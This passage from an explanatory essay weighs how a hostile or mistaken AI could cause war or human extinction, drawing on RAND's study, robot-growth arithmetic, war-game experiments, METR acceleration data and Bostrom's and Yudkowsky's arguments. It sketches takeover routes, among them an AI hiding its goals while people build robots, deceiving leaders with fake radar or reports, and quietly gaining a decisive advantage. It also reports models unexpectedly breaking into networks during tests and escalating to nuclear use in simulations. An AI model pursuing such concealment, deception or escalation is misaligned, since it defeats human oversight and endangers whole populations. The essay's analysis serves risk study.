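The periods in this table span most of the gap between Cotra's and Lee's forecasts. If the number of robots doubles every year, it will reach 100 million within about a decade. If it keeps growing as slowly as it has recently, that will take closer to Lee's 50 years. Neither forecaster calculated a date this way, and all these periods begin only once robots can do all the work of making robots. Lee separately guesses that going from a good prototype to at least 100 million affordable robots would take 10 to 20 years.

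The faster columns would also require enormous factory output. In the 5.7-year case, the last full doubling would add about 41 million robots in about three weeks, whereas the world's car makers build roughly 5 million vehicles in that time. If the growth rate doubled after every doubling, the thirteenth doubling would take about two hours. Davidson and Hadshar argue that very fast growth is possible by noting that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. But rats produce offspring from the food they eat, while making robots requires chip plants.

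### Wartime factories and today's shortages

Wartime mobilisation shows how fast factories can expand when a government gives them priority over nearly everything else. The United States built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, which is four doublings in four years. It did this with human workers and 1940s technology, so a one-year doubling is plausible.

But growth in aircraft production slowed. Output roughly tripled in 1941 and rose by only about 12% in 1944, partly because the factories had turned to larger planes. Much of the early increase came from converting car plants and hiring people from other jobs, which a country can do only once. Robot makers could also take over existing factories, as Davidson and Hadshar expect, so the first few doublings might be fast. Later ones would depend on new factories, mines and power stations.

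Some of these supplies are already short. AI companies can't get enough memory chips or capacity to package chips into finished processors, and new data centres have to wait for connections to the power grid. AI-controlled robots would compete for the same chips and electricity. Davidson and Hadshar reply that shortages of resources have never capped economic growth, because people find substitutes, use less or mine more. That record comes from economies that usually grow by a few per cent a year and have decades to adjust. An economy that doubled every year would run into each shortage sooner and have far less time to get around it.

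A hostile AI wouldn't have to solve these problems itself. Companies want cheap labour and governments want stronger armies, so both will pay for better robots and automated factories whether or not an AI encourages them. An AI that could hide its goals might do best to work obediently for years while people built the machines that would replace them. An AI that tried to take over sooner would still need people and would have to fight with weapons people had already made.

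## Could a hostile AI use weapons that already exist?

An AI that attacked before it had its own robots and factories could still use existing weapons. If it started a war between two countries, the harm would be at least as great as if their leaders had started it. A full nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and perhaps billions through famine.

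AI and war are therefore not fully separate threats, and anyone who adds up the expected deaths from each may count some deaths twice. Suppose a nuclear war that would kill 400 million people has a 5% chance this century without AI and a 6% chance with it. The extra percentage point adds 4 million expected deaths, which a forecaster could count under war or AI but not both.

A war that an AI started might also be harder to end. Governments usually have reasons to negotiate, but an AI that wanted people dead could keep sending false reports to both sides after talks began. But people still fuel, load and repair most conventional weapons, and they could stop if they found out who started the war and why.

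### How could an AI get nuclear weapons fired?

The most detailed public study of this question is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. RAND, an American research organisation that works mainly on national security, published it in May 2025. The report covers three ways that AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons: a government might deliberately give AI a part in nuclear decisions, an AI might deceive the people making those decisions, or an AI might take control of the weapons without permission. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* summarises all three.

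Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, and Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests extending the agreement to all nuclear-armed states. One concern in the paper is that the data available in peacetime differ from what an AI would face in a crisis. According to Futurism, a senior American official also told reporters that the administration supports human control over nuclear weapons.

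These promises cover the decision to launch, but AI could influence a leader long before then. Hirsh (2025), in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, reports that experts find it increasingly hard to separate nuclear decisions from conventional ones. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists said that, as far as his organisation could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether or how AI should be part of nuclear command and control.

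The second route, deception, could take a "soft" or a "hard" form. Soft deception means persuading leaders over time that an enemy is about to attack or that only a nuclear strike will work. Hard deception means giving them fake technical data, such as a false radar signal of a missile.

A false warning doesn't always provoke a launch. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. An AI could fake a more convincing attack, but it would have to make satellites, radar and human reports agree, and keep up the deception while officers checked them against each other.

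The third route would probably be through computer networks. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their software unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during internal tests. Launching a missile would be much harder, because governments design launch systems to block outsiders and to require people to carry out some of the steps.

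For a human-level AI, deception looks the most promising of the three, because it needs only abilities the AI already has and the people it deceives already control the weapons.

### Why would an AI want military power?

An AI could seek weapons without hating anyone. In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* (2018), Turchin and David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after global disasters, argue that military power would help an AI with rivals pursue almost any goal. Suppose one AI's goal is to make paperclips, another's is to cure cancer, and each might switch the other off. Both have a reason to prepare to fight, with physical weapons or by attacking each other's software. Weapons would also strengthen their position in negotiations, even if the weapons were never used.

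Turchin and Denkenberger expect an AI's drive for military power to depend on how fast it improves itself and how many rivals it has. An AI with several near-equals would have a great deal to fear, and so would need an army more than one far ahead of everyone else, which might hardly need one at all. They describe three ways this drive could end in catastrophe: an AI might use nuclear weapons against its rivals, blackmail people by threatening a global disaster, or fight another AI in a war that kills bystanders. They think the pursuit of military power could make even a benevolent AI dangerous.

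Turchin and Denkenberger expect an AI's drive to acquire weapons to merge with national defence. Armed forces want capable AI, and an AI that wants weapons could get them more easily from an army than by building them in secret. They think developing an AI for defence would make it improve faster but distort its values.

The argument gives a good reason to expect an AI with rivals to want military power, but a much weaker one to expect it to start a nuclear war. Countries also have rivals and want weapons, yet no two nuclear-armed countries have fought a nuclear war. An AI that still depended on human workers and power stations would have an extra reason to avoid one. Successful blackmail would avoid the destruction, but threatening a disaster would reveal the AI, and governments might not believe it would destroy its own electricity supply.

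A hostile AI might still start a war if it didn't care about surviving or if it wrongly expected the fighting to stay small, a mistake people have often made.

### Could an AI use these weapons to kill everyone?

RAND's researchers asked whether AI could cause human extinction, a stricter question than whether it could cause a terrible war. As Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, they started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They reasoned that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for an AI to kill them all with any tools it might have. They then looked for a scenario that would disprove the hypothesis.

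They examined three methods: nuclear weapons, pathogens (organisms that cause disease) and malicious geoengineering, which means deliberately changing the climate to do harm.

| Method | RAND's finding on extinction |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No plausible way for AI to overcome the existing constraints |
| Pathogens | Unable to determine whether this is a likely extinction risk, but unable to rule it out |
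| Geoengineering | A true extinction threat, though it is unclear how AI would help to bring it about |

Research on nuclear war also suggests that some people would survive. Vermeer argues that even if an AI launched every warhead at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less soot than the asteroid impact that probably killed the dinosaurs.

RAND concluded that a nuclear war caused by AI would not kill everyone, but it did not rule out AI causing one. The finding is therefore far more reassuring about the risk of extinction than about whether hostile AI could be as dangerous as war.

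The main obstacle to causing human extinction with pathogens would be the people who escaped the first outbreak. Even a disaster that killed 99% of humanity would leave more than 80 million people alive, many of them in isolated places. An AI would have to find and kill these survivors too, but RAND concluded that the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died.

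The geoengineering result came closest to overturning the hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries or longer. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. But somebody would have to build an enormous chemical industry and keep its purpose secret until it was too late to stop the warming. An AI might help with the planning and deception, but the RAND researchers weren't sure what it would contribute that people couldn't.

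Only the nuclear scenario relies mainly on weapons that already exist. To use either of the other methods, an AI would need laboratories or chemical plants, and people or robots to run them. It would therefore face many of the same delays as an AI trying to build a robot army.

### What would an AI need in order to cause extinction?

RAND identified four conditions for extinction that apply to all three methods:

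- The AI must have the goal of causing human extinction.
- It must be able to work through the computers that control key physical systems.
- It must be able to survive and operate without people to maintain it.
- It must be able to persuade or deceive people so that they help it and don't discover its plan.

Vermeer writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident and that each would be "immensely challenging" to carry out, but RAND did not conclude that extinction was impossible.

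A hostile AI could cause a world war without meeting all of these conditions. It might start a war to weaken a government that threatened it, without wanting extinction. It wouldn't need to be able to survive without people, because most wars leave survivors and working power stations. Deception alone might be enough if the people it deceived controlled the weapons. For an AI, extinction is therefore harder to cause than a global catastrophe by a wider margin than the death tolls suggest.

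### What did RAND's critics say?

RAND itself saw a weakness in examining each method separately. An attacker could combine methods, for instance by following a pandemic with nuclear strikes on the places where people survived, so neither attack would have to kill everyone. Combining methods makes extinction more plausible, but it would also require the AI to control several dangerous technologies at once.

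The main published reply is Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. The Observatory, a nonprofit that works on extinction risks, argued that RAND was overconfident and had paid too little attention to what happens after people lose control. An AI that ruled the world could order part of the population to kill the rest, or have a few people make weapons under a false pretext. The Observatory pointed out that past genocides needed little technology once the killers had power. An AI in permanent control could also have billions of years to kill everyone, so if a first attack left survivors, it could attack again.

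A commenter objected that this changed the question. RAND had deliberately considered only the methods an AI might use to cause extinction, and controlling a government doesn't make nuclear weapons better at killing people in remote places. The commenter also thought that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and that a critic who rejected RAND's findings should start by describing a strategy that would work.

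The Observatory is right that RAND's three scenarios leave out the slow killing of a population that can no longer resist. But its argument starts from an AI that already controls the world, and gaining that control would be the hardest part. Until an AI has done so, it still faces the obstacles RAND describes. Once it has, people are already permanently disempowered, and extinction depends mainly on what the AI wants.

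### Could AI start a war by mistake?

An AI with no goals of its own could also help start a war. Lillis and Cohen (2026) described such a case for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military began preparing to intercept it.

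The warning came from an analyst in US special operations who had asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report. According to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), military leaders are used to treating such reports as reliable, so the formatting may have done as much harm as the original error.

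According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board the ship, and one of them and a third source said military aircraft were in the air. Officials looked into the report only shortly before the operation and found that AI had helped to write it. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

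The evidence for this episode is thin. The later accounts rest on CNN's report, whose sources are unnamed, and the Pentagon did not comment. CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying or whether the analyst had used a commercial chatbot or a government system.

Even if every detail is right, boarding a ship is several steps short of war. China might have protested, seized an American ship in return or fired on the boarding party. Biddle writes that the episode could have led to human extinction. That is hard to accept, since even a full nuclear war would probably leave survivors. But he makes a good point about priorities. Public debate that month was about AI escaping human control, while people were supervising this AI the whole time.

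In this episode, the military acted on a false report that nobody had designed to deceive it. A hostile AI that wanted a war could write a more convincing one and fabricate supporting evidence for officials who checked it. But officials did check the report, and a plan that depended on many false reports would give them many chances to notice the deception.

### Why might people fail to catch the error?

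People don't always check what a machine tells them. Defense One (2026) reports that researchers at Wharton, a business school, found that people who use language models spend less and less time examining the answers. These users relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender".

Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that even accurate information may not prevent a catastrophe. Their main concern is "psychic numbing", in which people's feelings don't keep pace with the number of victims. A leader can understand that a strike would kill a million people and still feel little more than if it killed ten thousand. The leader can also picture saving their own troops much more easily than a famine on another continent two years later.

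They illustrate this with a survey experiment on nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a hypothetical ground war with Iran that the United States could win, but with more American deaths. A nuclear strike on a major city would end the war sooner and prevent those deaths. Among participants told that the strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, 31.6% supported it. Support was only four percentage points lower, at 27.6%, among those told it would kill 2 million.

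The participants later saw both strikes side by side. Support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1%, but 40% now favoured one of the two nuclear strikes. Slovic and Lin conclude that the comparison made 100,000 deaths look more acceptable. But about 35% favoured the smaller strike, not much more than the 31.6% who had backed it when it was the only option, so the evidence for this effect is weak, and much weaker than the evidence for numbing.

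AI could make these weaknesses worse by sending leaders more warnings, images and interpretations than they can take in. Slovic and Lin imagine an AI that correctly detects missile launchers moving, and an official who worries that the movement might be preparation for an attack. If the next alert is already arriving, the official has less time to find an innocent explanation.

The survey doesn't test this part of the argument, because its participants were members of the public with no advisers, and no AI took part. Better AI might also give leaders more time, for example by ruling out a false alarm sooner or by showing them what a strike would do to the world's food supply. Whether AI makes war by mistake more likely depends on how armed forces use it, and the Chinese ship is a warning about one such use.

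### What do language models do in war games?

Hirsh describes war games in which Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a war-gaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, had five language models act as leaders in fictional crises. Most of the models tended to escalate.

Schneider also co-wrote *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each simulation, eight copies of the same model ran imaginary countries and chose from a list of actions ranging from diplomacy to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated in hard-to-predict ways. They often entered arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The worst was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions or avoid harm.

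Newer models still have this problem. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google against each other as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In almost all of the 21 games, at least one model used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. Threats more often provoked the other side than made it back down, and no model chose to give in or withdraw, however badly it was losing.

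These games don't show that a model would do the same in a real crisis. Nobody dies in a game, and the models may have treated it as a story in which someone eventually fires. Offering nuclear options in a game about a nuclear crisis also encourages players to use them. Human players escalate in war games too. When Max Lamparth and colleagues gave national security experts and language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China, the two groups broadly agreed but differed considerably in which actions they chose.

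The results are still a good reason to keep such models away from decisions about war. None of the models had hostile goals, so a government that took their advice could end up in a war that no person or machine intended. According to Futurism, some commanders want a system that can draw on the results of war games during a crisis. The experts it cites fear that the promise of human control will erode as Russia and China bring AI into their own command systems, or that a flawed AI will convince officials that war is unavoidable.

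### Will AI cause the next big war?

Other specialists think that fears of AI starting a war are exaggerated. In the 2026 AI Frontiers article *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, the defence writer Peter W. Singer argues that AI won't start a nuclear war anytime soon and that the fear of it distracts from more realistic threats. That fear was one of the reasons the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists gave in 2026 for moving its Doomsday Clock, a symbol of how close the world is to disaster, to 85 seconds to midnight. The clock stood at 12 minutes to midnight after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

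In *Six ways AI could cause the next big war, and why it probably won't* (2025), Zachary Burdette and colleagues, another group at RAND, similarly conclude that AI probably won't cause a major war. One possibility they consider is that AI might shift the balance of power between countries. A country might then attack because it expected to win easily, or because it feared that a rival would soon be able to.

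History gives some support to this view. Countries usually fight over territory, security or who should govern, and a new technology rarely creates such a dispute by itself. Shifts in power are common, and most don't lead to war. Leaders would also find it hard to tell how much military advantage a rival's AI gave it, and that uncertainty is a poor basis for starting a war that might turn nuclear.

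But this argument is mainly about wars that leaders choose, and it is less reassuring about wars that start by mistake. Suppose that armed forces had one serious AI-related false alarm a year, and that each had a 1% chance of leading to war. Anyone who predicted after each alarm that war wouldn't follow would be right 99% of the time, but the chance of at least one war in ten years would be about 10%. Nobody knows the real figures. Checks may improve after each alarm, or they may get worse if officials come to trust systems that have usually been right.

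Such a war could break out without a hostile AI playing any part in it. A hostile AI would still matter, because it would have much better opportunities to do harm if officials already acted on machine-written reports without asking where they came from.

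## What would superintelligence add?

A human-level AI would mostly use known methods, such as forging a report or renting a server under a false name, and people can prepare for those. Writers who consider superintelligence a different kind of threat expect it to find methods that nobody has prepared for, faster than anyone could respond. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares humanity's position to that of gorillas, which are stronger than people but now depend on people for their survival. People took much of the gorillas' forest for other uses without fighting a war, using plans and tools that gorillas couldn't understand.

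### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom lists six tasks that would matter most to an AI seeking power: strategy, persuasion, hacking, technology research, economically productive work and improving its own intelligence. He says an AI that is good enough at one of these has a "superpower". Human-level AIs could do all six to some extent, so what superintelligence would add depends on how much difference greater ability makes to each.

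Superintelligence would probably add least to economic productivity. Millions of human-level copies could already earn a great deal, at least until they drove down the price of their work. A superintelligence could sell things that nobody else knew how to make, which would keep its profits high for longer.

Human-level AIs can already break into poorly defended computers. A superintelligence might find flaws in systems that experts consider secure, including military ones. But it could exploit only flaws that exist, and it could not use hacking to turn a key that must be turned by hand in a missile silo.

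In text conversations, AI already persuades people better than debate champions do. No experiment has shown that a chatbot can win lasting loyalty, but a superintelligence might. Bostrom worries most that it might talk its guards into letting it out.

Strategy could matter much more, because small improvements in judgement add up over a long plan. The would-be ruler who faces a thousand obstacles, with a 1% risk of failing at each, succeeds about once in 23,000 tries. If better planning cut that risk to 0.1%, the chance of success would be 37%.

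Superintelligence would change the threat most directly through technology research. A human-level AI would have to use existing weapons or wait for robots and factories, while a superintelligence might design weapons that nobody else had, or machines that could copy themselves without a modern chip industry. It would still need some way to build and test them.

Self-improvement matters most to Bostrom's argument because it could provide the other five. A human-level AI would at first improve itself only about as fast as its engineers could improve it. But self-improvement might not have to start with an AI that matches people at everything. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) includes among the possible starting points a "self-improvement specialist", an AI that is worse than people at most things but unusually good at programming and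 AI research.

### When does self-improvement speed up?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a still better one, which could do the same. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

Whether progress would speed up depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose AI systems do all AI research on a fixed number of chips. Progress speeds up if the amount of research they can do in a month more than doubles each time the total amount of research ever done doubles, and slows down if it less than doubles.

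If the figure is two, each doubling of ability takes about 1.4 times as much research as the one before. But the AI doing the research now works twice as fast, so each doubling takes about 70% as long as the last. If the figure is one half, each doubling takes four times as much research as the one before, so an AI working twice as fast still needs twice as long. The table shows what happens when the first doubling takes a year.

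| Doublings of ability per doubling of research | Length of the first four doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 1,023 years |
| 0.8 | 12, 14, 17, 20 | 25 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1.25 | 12, 10, 9, 8 | 5.8 years |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3.3 years |

Whether the figure is just above or just below one makes less difference over a few years than one might expect. AI becomes 16 times as capable in 3.3 years if the figure is 1.25, and in 5.3 years if it is 0.8. The starting speed also matters. If the first doubling took one month instead of a year, every period in the table would be a twelfth as long.

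The formula can't hold forever, because with a figure of two it gives infinite ability after about 3.4 years. Research must eventually get harder or run into physical limits, and nobody knows how capable AI would be by then. Ten doublings would give about 1,000 times as much research per month, but some of that could come from more or faster copies of an AI that still thought much as people do.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the estimates of how fast robots could multiply, divides the process of AI improving AI into three stages in *Updates from METR report* (2026). More capable AI does more research work, more work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. The second stage could slow the whole process because research also needs computing power for experiments. Suppose that doubling the research work raises total effort by only half a doubling, because the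 AIs have to wait for results. Even if each doubling of effort produced 1.5 doublings of ability, doubling the research work would produce only 0.75 of a doubling in ability, and progress would slow.

Davidson thinks recent evidence makes an intelligence explosion more likely, but he says it "still could go either way". Even without one, he expects AI to improve two to three times as fast once AI does all the research.

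### Is AI progress accelerating?

Davidson was responding to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that AI was advancing about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the speedup, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

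Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also wrote that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even if we knew that progress had doubled in speed, we would also need to know how much research effort had grown to calculate the key quantity in the table.

METR's best-known measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR estimates it by timing people on a set of tasks, giving the model the same tasks, and fitting a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human times. According to METR (2026), the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found a more recent doubling time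 of about 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. If the recent pace continued for another year, the horizon would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

A model with a 27-hour horizon can't necessarily replace an employee for 27 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The human completion times are closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who already knows the project. A METR researcher warned in January that horizons vary enormously between kinds of work. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software, and one model's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes, according to METR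 (2026).

Models are also weaker on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But within a year, the newest models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of how long a task models can complete, based on METR's measure, with data on real work inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

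Time horizons are therefore good evidence that AI is rapidly gaining the programming skills it would need to improve itself. They provide much less evidence about strategy or persuasion, where success is harder to check. Epoch AI likewise found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures, and those three mainly cover programming and mathematics.

### What does OpenAI's loss record measure?

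Another piece of evidence comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss, often expressed as perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen before. A perplexity of four means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely options.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which reports the perplexity of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the logarithm of perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year until February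 2026 and about 14% a year after that.

That sevenfold change doesn't mean that AI is improving seven times as fast. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Loss did not reflect most of the progress in those years, so its recent steep fall may exaggerate the change.

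Two broader indices of ability show no similar break. METR has suggested that this might be because models differ in how well they use long answers, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports. Measurement problems could also have affected the record, since OpenAI used only a small sample of code and changed how its models divide text into pieces. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph comes from the way OpenAI measured loss, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

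A simpler explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. A forum user suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026), without claiming to be certain, that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If this is right, the loss should soon start falling more slowly again, whereas in an intelligence explosion it would keep falling quickly or speed up. A few models from one company over less than a year are too little evidence to tell which explanation is correct. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027.

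### From a head start to world domination

Acceleration would make a small lead much more valuable. If two companies' AIs both improved at the fastest rate in the table and one company was three months ahead, its AI would early on be about 16% more capable than its rival's. By the time the leading AI completed its tenth doubling, it would be about eleven times as capable as the other.

Bostrom argues that a lead in developing superintelligence could become a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to take complete control of the world. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb about four years after the United States, but if AI went from roughly human level to superintelligence in a few days, even a rival only a few months behind would be too late. If the change took decades, rivals would have time to catch up, and Bostrom thinks no single project would be likely to dominate.

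The United States didn't use its nuclear monopoly to take over the world, which is also a reason for doubt. Its leaders had few bombs at first and had to consider voters, allies and the soldiers who would do the fighting. Bostrom replies that a superintelligence might have fewer reasons to hold back. It could coordinate its own copies more easily than a government controls an army, and more resources might always help it achieve its goals. In his scenario, the AI improves itself, prepares in secret and acts openly only once people can no longer stop it.

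### Which events must all occur?

Barrett and Baum model the route to catastrophe as a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to work out how a nuclear power plant might fail. In their model, people build an AI that improves itself until it is superintelligent, gains a decisive strategic advantage, and uses it to cause a catastrophe. The catastrophe happens only if six conditions all hold, and people have some chance of preventing most of them.

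| Condition | What might stop it |
|---|---|
| Self-improvement can produce superintelligence | Nature, if it turns out to be impossible |
| People build an AI able to start the process | Review boards that block or redirect risky projects |
| Containment fails | Limits on the AI's hardware or software, other AIs that restrain it, or technology that enhances human abilities |
| Human efforts to give it safe goals fail | Safety research before and during self-improvement |
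| It doesn't make its own goals safe | Very intelligent minds might become cooperative, as some researchers expect |
| Nothing deters it | A threat to its interests, though Bostrom thinks none would work by this stage |

Barrett and Baum don't estimate any probabilities. If each condition had a 50% chance of holding once the earlier ones did, the chance of catastrophe would be 1.6%. At 80% each it would be 26%, and at 90% it would be 53%. Each condition may come about in many ways, even though a long list of conditions can make an event look unlikely. In the model, one approach to making an AI's goals safe can fail at ten points before or during self-improvement, for example because of a mistaken theory or a coding error. If each point independently had a 5% chance of failure, the approach would fail about 40% of the time.

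The model also shows why it's hard to say whether people should build such an AI early or late. An early one would probably run on slower hardware, so it would improve more slowly and be easier to contain. But researchers would have had less time to learn how to give it safe goals.

In their model, Barrett and Baum assume that losing control to a superintelligence isn't a catastrophe in itself. For anyone who thinks it is, only the top three rows have to hold. If each has an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all three hold is about half.

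### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect almost all of these conditions to hold. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, whose "Scary Idea" Goertzel criticised in 2010.

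Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers train a modern AI until it behaves well, without writing its goals into its program or knowing what goals it has acquired. Evolution shaped people in a similarly indirect way. It favored ancestors who ate energy-rich food, but people now make sweeteners that taste like sugar and provide almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's goals to stray from its training in ways that are just as hard to predict, and think very few of the possible outcomes would include a good future for people.

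They also expect a superintelligence to win in ways that people can't foresee. An Aztec who saw Spanish ships arrive couldn't have guessed that the strangers carried guns. A person playing a strong chess program can't predict its moves, but can be confident that it will win. If these comparisons hold, we can't learn much about how a superintelligence would attack from a list of known weapons, such as the three that RAND examined.

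People also wouldn't get a second attempt. Engineers usually learn from failures, but they can test a safety method only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, and it then has to work the first time on an AI that could. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs. Space agencies have lost probes despite careful tests, and they at least understood how the probes worked. The comparison is stronger the more a superintelligence would differ from the AIs already tested, and critics dispute how different it would be.

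The AI wouldn't have to hate people to kill most of them. In the book's fictional scenario, an AI called Sable needs human workers at first, so it spreads an engineered disease that weakens humanity without wiping it out. Once machines can do the work, it no longer needs people, and they might build a rival. People also need land, energy and materials that it could use for something else. Most people would then die for much the same reason that animals die when builders clear a forest.

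### What would happen to the limits on war?

Each limit on war depends on circumstances that a superintelligence might change. An AI with its own automated industry could keep producing weapons long after an army would have run out, and new designs might not need scarce materials such as enriched uranium.

Surrender and negotiation would help only if people still had something to offer, and a superintelligence that could do everything for itself might want nothing from them. Threats would also fail if it could disable people's weapons first or had enough copies in enough places to survive an attack.

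After a nuclear war, survivors in places like New Zealand would only have to hold out until harvests recovered. A superintelligence could keep looking for survivors, or expand until they had nowhere to live.

Waste heat is one way expansion alone could be enough. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, while Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. After ten doublings, industry would use about 20,000 terawatts. If that energy came from nuclear fusion, the heat would warm the planet by around 10°C, and each further doubling would add more. The first ten doublings would take a decade at one a year, which is optimistic even for an economy run by robots. Solar power would add much less heat, but collecting that much on the ground would take up a large share of the world's land, including land people need to grow food.

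## Why are superintelligence scenarios contested?

To kill or replace everyone, a superintelligence would have to improve far beyond human ability, turn that ability into power, invent things that work without years of testing, and do all this before any rival catches up. Sceptics have disputed each of these steps, and some also object that nobody could ever prove such a scenario wrong.

### Do good ideas get too hard to find?

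In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad is willing to assume that AI will approach human intelligence, but he doubts that it would then keep improving faster and faster. In one of Bostrom's models, an AI's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and would become infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks that predicting such growth requires strong evidence, and that showing that it is possible isn't enough.

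Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that research gets harder over time. He compares it to fishing in a deep pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Chip makers doubled the capacity of their hardware about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by the end this took 18 times as much research as at the start. Thorstad argues that AIs doing research would face the same decline, because the problems themselves get harder no matter who works on them.

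The chip figures support him less than they seem to. At one doubling every two years, capacity doubled about 21 times in that period while research effort doubled about four times, so each doubling of research came with about five doublings of capacity. Self-improvement speeds up if the equivalent figure for AI is above one. An intelligence explosion is therefore possible even if research gets steadily harder, as long as the AIs doing it improve quickly enough. But the comparison leaves out the money and time that chip makers spent on new plants, which an AI couldn't replace by thinking faster.

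Thorstad also warns that one slow step can hold back the whole process. If AI could do nine-tenths of the work instantly but couldn't speed up the rest, progress would be only ten times as fast.

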